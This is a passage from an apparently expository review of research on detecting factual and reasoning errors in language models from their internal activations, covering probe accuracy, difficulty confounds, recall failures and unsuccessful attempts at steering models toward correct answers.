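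To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens, so that later tokens could no longer draw on them, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If P is the distribution before blocking and Q the distribution after it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If blocking changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.19, and the answer depended heavily on the subject. If blocking changes them only to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.007.

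The cut-off was the average divergence for the correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors therefore make up 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors and 14 per cent of Mistral's. These shares depend on a fairly strict cut-off, based on how much correct answers rely on the subject on average, and some correct answers fall below it. A lower cut-off would have classed more errors as associated.

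The labels also do not show what the model associated with the subject. Blocking attention hides the name as well as any stored facts about the person, and a name gives clues about language, period and sex. If a model guesses "Ivan" as the father of someone with a Russian surname, its answer may depend heavily on the subject even if it has no stored facts about that person.

### Why popular subjects are harder

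Guessing from names is probably not the main source of associated errors, because they are rare among obscure people, whose names give similar clues. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often they appear in training text. For LLaMA, the least and most viewed groups differed greatly:

| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
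|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

On the most viewed subjects, 29 per cent of errors (14 of every 48) are associated, compared with about 1 per cent on the least viewed. LLaMA is right far more often about well-known people, but a larger share of its mistakes about them are associated errors, which probes struggle to find. A detector that caught every unassociated error but no associated ones, and flagged no correct answers, would let through 66 of every 100 answers about popular subjects. Of those 66, 14 would be false, which is a high rate for any tool whose users mostly ask about well-known things.

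Popularity also affects the activations. The subject's vectors had almost the same average length in associated errors as in correct answers, but in unassociated errors they were about 5 per cent shorter in the middle layers. The difference is clearer at the prompt's last token. There, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers, vectors within each group had an average similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the average had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

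Information about the subject that reaches the last token pushes the vector in a direction that varies from subject to subject. If little arrives, the vectors stay close together because they mostly reflect the shared template. A probe can therefore find unassociated errors by recognising this cluster. Associated errors don't form a separate cluster but mix with the correct answers. A probe might still tell them apart, since two groups can overlap in most of their thousands of dimensions and separate along one. Training probes on associated errors and correct answers tests this more directly.

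### How well each method detected the errors

Each detector learned from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and the researchers tested it on 200 more of each. They repeated this with five random splits. They also tested a measure based on agreement between five sampled answers, with 200 examples per group. The AUROC values were:

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
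|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.81–0.84 |

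Some of Mistral's entries are ranges because the figures in the paper's main text and appendix differ, but the pattern is the same with either set. Excluding the agreement test, AUROC on LLaMA ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated ones.

An AUROC of 0.69 means that the activations contain some information about associated errors, but too little for most uses. With a cut-off of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 60 per cent of the associated errors and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of the correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87 and 7.5 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 reduced the false positives in the associated test to 23 per cent, but the probe caught only 43 per cent of the errors.

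Token probability did not help detect associated errors. Simhi and colleagues, whose work *Confidently Wrong* (2026) summarises, argue that methods based on uncertainty mostly miss errors made with high certainty, and they propose probes instead. The LLaMA results partly support this argument, since the last-token probe gave a signal for associated errors.

A single score for all errors can hide this weakness. When one detector scores both types of error, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two types, weighted by how common each type is. If a single probe could match both of LLaMA's last-token results, its AUROC on the full set of errors would be

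0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

On the most viewed subjects it would be 0.86, which still looks good. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture by adding associated errors to the training data, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

This makes some favourable results hard to interpret. *H-Neurons* (2025), for instance, describes a logistic regression that uses a small set of neurons and detects errors robustly in six models. Its tests covered familiar facts, new domains and complete fabrications. The errors on familiar facts probably include both associated and unassociated ones, so the classifier could do well on average and still do poorly on the associated ones.

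The probes in this experiment may also miss some of the information in the activations. The last-token probe read the final layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Reading at the exact answer token, as Orgad and colleagues did, might help with associated errors, because the activations there could reflect how well the answer fits both the subject and the relation. The experiment also covered only four relations and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

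Cheang and colleagues then tried refusal tuning, further training that teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. They paired 1,000 errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82 per cent of new unassociated cases. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new associated cases. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28 per cent of the associated cases, but it also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

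### Are the results circular?

Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues made the labels. They selected the associated errors for their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so those errors were bound to show it. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens and, separately, the vector at the prompt's last token. Both interventions strongly affected the output for correct answers and associated errors, but affected it much less for unassociated errors.

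This only partly answers the objection. The subject's vectors can influence the model's next token only through attention, so an answer that depends on attention to the subject will nearly always depend on those vectors too. The page views are better evidence because they come from outside the model. The labelling also can't fully explain the weak detection. If the activations held a clear sign of falsehood unrelated to how strongly the model relied on the subject, a probe could still have learned it from the associated errors.

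Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, which did not use attention to label anything. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. For each attribute, a person had the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise a random one. At ρ = 0 a surname carries no information about the attributes, while at ρ = 0.9 it predicts most of them.

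Some detectors, including a linear probe and measures based on perplexity, entropy and attention, worked well at ρ = 0 but did much worse as ρ rose. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented biographies to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Refusal tuning also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. A strong surname pattern probably lets the model answer questions about people outside its training data much as it answers questions about people in it. The result is especially useful because the researchers varied only the strength of the association.

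Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two existing models, using SimpleQA. They couldn't set the strength of the associations in these models' training data, so they estimated it from Wikipedia:

overlap = (articles that mention both question and answer entities) / (articles that mention either)

They used the model's own answer here, right or wrong. Detection steadily worsened as the overlap increased, and most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. These questions may also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, but it does suggest that the problem extends beyond family relations and birth dates.

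### Changes in wording and more realistic text

The prompts so far have been clean, standard sentences. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when true and false statements look less like ordinary text. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements and swapped the true and false labels to match.

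Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, to rule out the possibility that existing probes had failed to transfer. A drop in performance then suggests that the activations themselves separate true statements from false ones less well.

They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, calculated from the probability p_i that the model gives to each of the N tokens:

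perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity is 10. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements in their original wording, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. It also fell on three harder datasets and in most of the models, though by very different amounts. The drop was almost zero for Gemma-3 4B and greatest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the experiment. Translating the statements reduced AUROC especially sharply, even though it did not noticeably raise perplexity.

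On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, AUROC fell about as fast for questions the model had answered correctly in the usual format as for the full set.

The newly trained probes worked just as well on negated sentences, so Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers probably failed on sentences containing "not" because they didn't transfer to them, which new training could fix. New training recovered only part of the performance lost to typos and translation. Developers whose users make spelling mistakes or write in several languages should therefore test probes on such text, rather than assume that more training examples will fix the problem.

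As Haller and colleagues acknowledge, the changes were artificial. Some may have affected the meaning as well as the style, since a badly misspelt name can leave it unclear who the statement is about, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. The experiment gives good evidence that the signal depends on familiar wording, but it doesn't show how much worse a probe would perform on a typical paraphrase.

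The source of the text matters as well as its style. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same results. They suspected that the original false statements were too easy to detect, because they included claims such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They therefore used each model to help choose more plausible falsehoods from wrong completions whose perplexity was close to or lower than that of the true one. On Llama 2 7B, the best average accuracy was still 77 per cent on the new statements, compared with 83 per cent on the originals, so the classifiers could clearly detect more than absurd claims.

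Classifiers did far worse on answers that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept only those it got right about half the time. They trained classifiers on answers to questions from all but one quiz website and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 55 and 60 per cent at every layer they tried, for both Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b, and adjusting the cut-off did not help.

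This test is unusually hard because each question comes with both right and wrong answers. On an ordinary set of questions, a probe can score well just by detecting hard questions, since most answers to those are wrong. Here that gives it almost no advantage. Some of the high AUROCs in other trivia experiments may therefore come from detecting hard questions rather than false answers. The classifiers also used activations from only the last token, which Orgad and colleagues found works poorly for detecting errors, so using a better token might have raised the scores.

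### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared what models have stored with what they can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of its gradable responses to either task were correct, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions. Two asked for the fact in the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

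By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without intermediate reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and 5 to 20 per cent of those that were not stored. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, since each question needed just one fact.

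The gap between storage and recall arises partly from the definitions, because a fact must pass one test to count as stored but four to count as known. But the gap was also wider for facts from less viewed pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least viewed. Models also did worse on most reverse questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers, which suggests that they had stored the link but could not retrieve it in that direction.

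Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. Despite the apparent conflict, this is probably compatible with the results of Haller and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the source with natural rephrasings, and they looked at answers rather than activations. Haller and colleagues used typos and Yoda's word order, which depart much further from normal text.

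The difference between storage and recall affects how a probe's training data should be labeled. A model may answer a question wrongly when it replies at once but correctly when it reasons first. A probe trained on immediate answers would then wrongly flag correct answers that follow reasoning, so its labels should come from the way the model will actually answer. A probe that estimates how much the model has stored about a subject may instead miss errors, because it may give a low error score when the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it. In the Obama example, the model may have stored Honolulu but still answered Chicago. But recall failures are most common on obscure subjects, where associated errors are rare, so recall failures and associated errors can't be the same group. Neither team sorted its errors in both ways, so how far the groups overlap is unknown.

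A fact that the model has stored but fails to recall could also help a detector. If the activations contained the correct answer, a probe could compare it with what the model wrote, much as Sun and colleagues did with digits. Calderon and colleagues tested only the models' behaviour, so their results do not show whether a probe could read such a fact when the model makes the mistake.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied where in the answer retrieval fails by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The entropy of the model's own first-token probabilities also predicted errors, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, so some of these failures can be detected from the output.

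However, the correct first token can help a model guess the answer. A model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris without having stored the fact. To test this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases. Guessing from the first token alone should have given about 50 per cent, so the models seem to have stored some knowledge of the answers.

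That preference would be of limited use for detecting errors. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try many possible first characters without telling it the answer, it was usually more confident in the wrong start it had preferred from the beginning. An error detector has to judge that preferred answer, so relying on the model's confidence would tend to make it accept the mistake.

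## Predicting a wrong answer while the model reasons

A model can recall a date in a few tokens, but its chain of thought on a hard problem can run to thousands. A probe that detected early that an attempt was failing would let software abandon it, try again or ask a person. It could also let the software stop a model that keeps rechecking a correct answer. Researchers have reported early signals of this kind in several experiments. But much of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is, and predicting a failure doesn't by itself produce a better answer.

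### Intermediate answers

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route. One trace (the full reasoning from one attempt) can therefore contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, labelled each of these answers separately. They started a new chunk of the trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbour that had one. If a model working on the clip problem wrote that 48 + 24 is 62, then "wait", and then corrected the sum to 72, its trace would give one wrong chunk and one right one.

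The probe's input was the last layer's activations at each chunk's last token. The probe was a small neural network, but for many combinations of model and dataset the best version had no hidden layer and was therefore linear. The table shows AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. AIME is a math competition for strong secondary-school students, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

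| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Training a probe on AIME itself gave a score of about 0.80 for this model and more than 0.9 for the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, though the larger model's test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

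Logic gave the weakest results, and poor transfer explains only part of that. The probe trained on MATH scored only 0.04 lower than one trained on KnowLogic, which reached 0.67. The main problem is that the probes detected a weaker signal in logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained more on mathematics than on logic. Multiple-choice labels may also be noisier, since a model can reason badly and still choose the right letter.

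The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are right. The logic-trained probe had an error of 0.31 on AIME, even though its AUROC was 0.81. A developer could use such a probe to rank answers but would need new data to set a cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues also read activations before the model had written the intermediate answer. Probe accuracy rose from about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a chunk to 79 per cent at the end. However, about 77 per cent of the chunks in the training data were correct, so a probe that labelled every chunk correct might do about as well.

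In a practical test, the software ended the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 24 per cent fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy went from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. At 0.9, it wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent for the probe at the same number of tokens. The probe saved tokens by removing unnecessary checks after a right answer, but it did not increase the number of problems solved.

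### Does the text conceal the error?

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that activations reveal errors that the written reasoning does not show. They trained logistic regression on activations at the last token of the whole trace, using 100 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They then tested five of their nine models on 200 other problems.

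| Model | Problems solved | AUROC on the 100 training problems (cross-validated) | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
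| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |

Cross-validation trains the probe on four fifths of the problems and tests it on the rest, repeating until each fifth has been tested. Yuan and colleagues also used these scores to choose the layer, and they had only 100 problems, so the scores are unreliable. The smallest model's AUROC fell by almost 0.2 on new problems. The 72B model's score, the highest in the table, was not checked on new problems.

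Most of the detailed results concern Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the best held-out score. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87. A probe on the first step alone reached 0.787, while a classifier trained on the text of that step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues treat the 0.197 difference as information that is not visible in the text.

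The text classifier is too weak to support that conclusion. It weighs word frequencies, ignores word order and can't check a calculation. In the researchers' example, a model works out that a herd gives 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplies by 30 to get a week's supply. The model rated its confidence at 5 and the probe gave an error score of 0.932, but any attentive reader would see the mistake too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a somewhat better text classifier, with eleven features such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking. On full traces from two Qwen3 models, this classifier reached 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the paper's probe.

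Yuan and colleagues also give inconsistent values for their headline AUROC, which is for the full trace of the 3B model. They report 0.953 in a test with 200 problems and 0.800 in a test with 89, without explaining the difference. They say the first step captures 98 per cent of full-trace performance, but they use the lower figure to calculate this. With 0.953, it would be 83 per cent. The confidence interval for the first step's AUROC is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840.

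Another problem is that the chain of thought was limited to 512 tokens. The 72B model solved 33 per cent of the problems and the 14B model 65 per cent, which is hard to explain unless many of the larger model's solutions were cut off. A probe reading the last token could distinguish a trace that stops mid-calculation from one that ends with an answer line, without detecting any mathematical error. The five models with cross-validated scores above 0.9 all solved 53 per cent of the problems or fewer, as one would expect if truncation were inflating the scores, though Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern.

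Cutting off a model's answers at a token limit can change many of their correctness labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) audited his GSM8K labels and found that 60.6 per cent of a model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2 per cent of the answers that his software could read were correct. Many of the answers originally labelled as errors were unfinished solutions.

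The appendix to *Hidden Error Awareness* contains one test outside mathematics, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. For the 7B model, a probe trained on ARC scored 0.69 on new questions and the MATH probe scored 0.55, so the MATH probe missed a usable signal. For the 3B model, which had an almost perfect score on mathematics, both probes scored 0.54. Describing the 3B result as a failure of transfer is misleading, because even the probe trained on ARC found almost no readable signal.

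### How much of the signal is difficulty?

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early in a reasoning trace a probe can predict failure. The study used 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. At fixed points in each trace, the probe read the last-layer activations of the latest four tokens. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 until about the hundredth token. The best score from token entropy and length combined was 0.59 at the eighth token.

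The probe's performance declined later in the trace, but David attributes this to selection. Short solutions to easy problems had finished by token 512, leaving only 566 of the 1,500 traces, most of them on hard problems. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant.

Four tokens is barely the start of a sentence, so there is hardly any reasoning to judge. A rough calculation shows how far difficulty alone could go. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Suppose a detector gives every hard problem the same high error score and every easy problem the same low one. A random wrong answer belongs to a hard problem with probability 0.82, and a random right answer to an easy one with probability 0.73. Counting ties as half,

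AUROC = 0.82 × 0.73 + ½ × (0.82 × 0.27 + 0.18 × 0.73) ≈ 0.77

This detector's score approaches 0.84 without using any of the solution's text. David's probe also worked within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones after four tokens, but problems within a group still differ in difficulty. Activations carry information about that difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that linear probes on several reasoning models explained between 22 and 37 per cent of the variation in difficulty among programming problems, after removing the effect of length.

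Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of a high score with a simple identity:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on the rest. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5. With λ = 0.05, a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 within problems and 0.9 between them would still have an overall AUROC of 0.88. David had one solution per problem, so λ was 0 and his result can't show whether the probe's score reflected anything about the attempt.

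Bulut rebuilt the probe on a public collection of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 within problems and did no better than chance at any of the ten positions up to token 512. Bulut then subtracted each problem's average activation before training, to help the probe find differences between attempts at the same problem. This raised the within-problem AUROC to 0.556 at token 32 and to between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions. Most of the increase came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong, and in two of them the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones.

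The reconstruction matches only the beginning of David's curve. Its pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32, while David's was still high. The two studies used different models, so at later positions Qwen3-8B may have carried some information about the attempt. But Bulut also shows that the published scores prove little without a control. He scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92 per cent of the problems had only one other attempt.

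Kirin found better evidence of a signal about the attempt, not just the difficulty of the question. His main model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs every token through the same layers four times. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of responses to artificial logic questions, excluding responses that had already stated an answer by then, and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758. On a further 1,164 questions, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted errors about as well as the activations, so question difficulty accounts for much of the result. But in 73 pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question, the probe scored the right one better 74 per cent of the time. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. A language model fine-tuned to predict errors from the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was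 in the text.

Yuan and colleagues did include a control for difficulty. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared error scores on the problems with both right and wrong traces. They report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts to AUROC by Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column uses that approximation:

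| Model | Problems with mixed results | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives the range of d as 0.55 to 0.83, but this leaves out the 14B model, and the upper end is higher than any value in the paper's table. The direction is reversed for the reasoning model, though with 14 problems this could be chance. For the 3B model, the score drops from about 0.95 across all problems to about 0.65 across repeated attempts at the same problem, which is still a signal but much weaker than the headline result suggests.

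Zhang and colleagues' data are better suited to controlling for this confound, because a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. But they pooled all the problems when calculating AUROC, and Bulut predicts that testing within each problem would lower their AUROC substantially. The trivia experiment by Servedio and colleagues suggested that the same confound affects recall.

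A developer can still use a difficulty signal to decide which questions to send to a larger model or a person, and the signal is available before the model has generated thousands of tokens. It can't help the developer choose between two attempts at the same question.

### When the model's choice becomes readable

In a related experiment, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared recall with harder reasoning, but they predicted which answer the model would give, not whether that answer was right. They gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which they describe as mostly recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

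The researchers tried three ways of predicting the model's final choice from part of its chain of thought. One used a probe on the activations up to that point. Another, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately. The third used another language model as a monitor, which received only the text and assessed whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often identified the final choice from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A large value means that the choice was readable in the activations before it was clear from the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS,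 the difference between the benchmarks was smaller, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary *Reasoning Theater* that the best attention probe was 88 per cent accurate on MMLU. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. Linear probes reading a single token reached at most 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A researcher who tried only linear probes might have concluded that the activations did not contain the model's choice of answer.

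The probe's confidence doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago might settle on Chicago immediately and then write three paragraphs weighing the alternatives. The probe's confidence in that choice would be high, just as it would if the choice were right. Boppana and colleagues did measure accuracy when they used the probe to stop reasoning early, by comparing its prediction with the correct answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of the model's usual accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33 per cent with no loss of accuracy. These results mainly show that the model would have given the same answer anyway, including when it was wrong.

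The difference between the two benchmarks may also be due more to difficulty than to recall. The final choice became readable later in smaller models than in DeepSeek-R1, even though the MMLU questions, and so the facts needed, were the same. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning helps with some recall. For an error detector, this likely means that on easy recall questions, most of the available evidence is present at the start and reading further adds little.

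### Why prediction has not led to correction

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve answers in four ways. In the simplest, the model wrote up to 12 solutions and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score. Accuracy with 12 solutions was:

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
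| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The right answer was usually among the 12 solutions, but the probe rarely picked it. This is expected if much of the probe's score reflects the problem's difficulty, which is the same for all 12. Majority voting, which counts only the final answers, did much better on the 3B model.

Selection has done somewhat better on factual questions, but the difference is too small to matter much. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for choosing among 32 answers from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the probe reached 77.8 per cent and majority voting 77.1. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the probe reached 45.8 per cent and majority voting 49.2. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 87.9 per cent on TriviaQA and 69.5 on NQ-open. On both kinds of task, the models produced many correct answers that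 neither method selected.

Some newer methods are meant to measure the attempt more directly. *CLUE* (2025) subtracts the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, to remove what comes from the prompt. *HSRM* (2026) trains a separate scoring model on the activations at the end of every reasoning step. Both are reasonable responses to the difficulty problem. Comparing them on attempts at the same question, with majority voting as the baseline, would show how far they solve it.

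In their second attempt, Yuan and colleagues asked the models to revise their answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on both models. Revising only the wrong answers, which would require a perfect probe, raised accuracy by just 1 point because the models could not correct their mistakes. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit with the wrong sums they flagged.

The other two methods changed the activations directly. In steering, Yuan and colleagues replaced each activation h with

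h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. At α = 1 this removes the part of h that lies along the error direction. At α = 8 it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. The best result was a gain of 4 points on the 7B model at α = 8, and the same setting cost the 3B model 6 points.

Finally, they mixed activations from a correct solution into the model's activations as it wrote a new one. An equal mix reduced accuracy from 65 per cent to zero on the 3B model and from 33 to 7 per cent on the 7B model. The researchers conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and plays no causal role. But activations also represent the particular words and numbers of a solution, so mixing two solutions could ruin the text whether or not the error signal has a causal role. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33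 to 47 per cent. These percentages match a set of about 15 problems, so the gain would be only two problems, which is poor evidence either way.

More careful work points to the same practical conclusion. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an arithmetic game in which it must combine some of six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might multiply 6 by 75, abandon that path, then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model has only 3 million parameters, which made a much wider search for useful directions practical. The researchers could also label every state by whether the target was still reachable, and every trace by whether it ended correctly.

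Linear probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards correct answers, using directions from probes, differences of means and direct optimisation. They varied the layer, component, token and strength, but no direction consistently improved the reasoning. This is strong evidence for that model, though a network of 3 million parameters trained on one game may not work like a general language model.

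Ordinary models give similar results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a direction that predicted whether a mistake would spread had no more effect than steering along a random one. Kirin tried to improve answers by steering, branching from altered activations, running the layers more times on questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small adapter, but none of these worked. He did find that withholding the 30 per cent of answers with the worst probe scores raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. A direction can reflect the quality of the reasoning even if the model doesn't use it to reason, so failed steering doesn't rule out using a probe as a warning.

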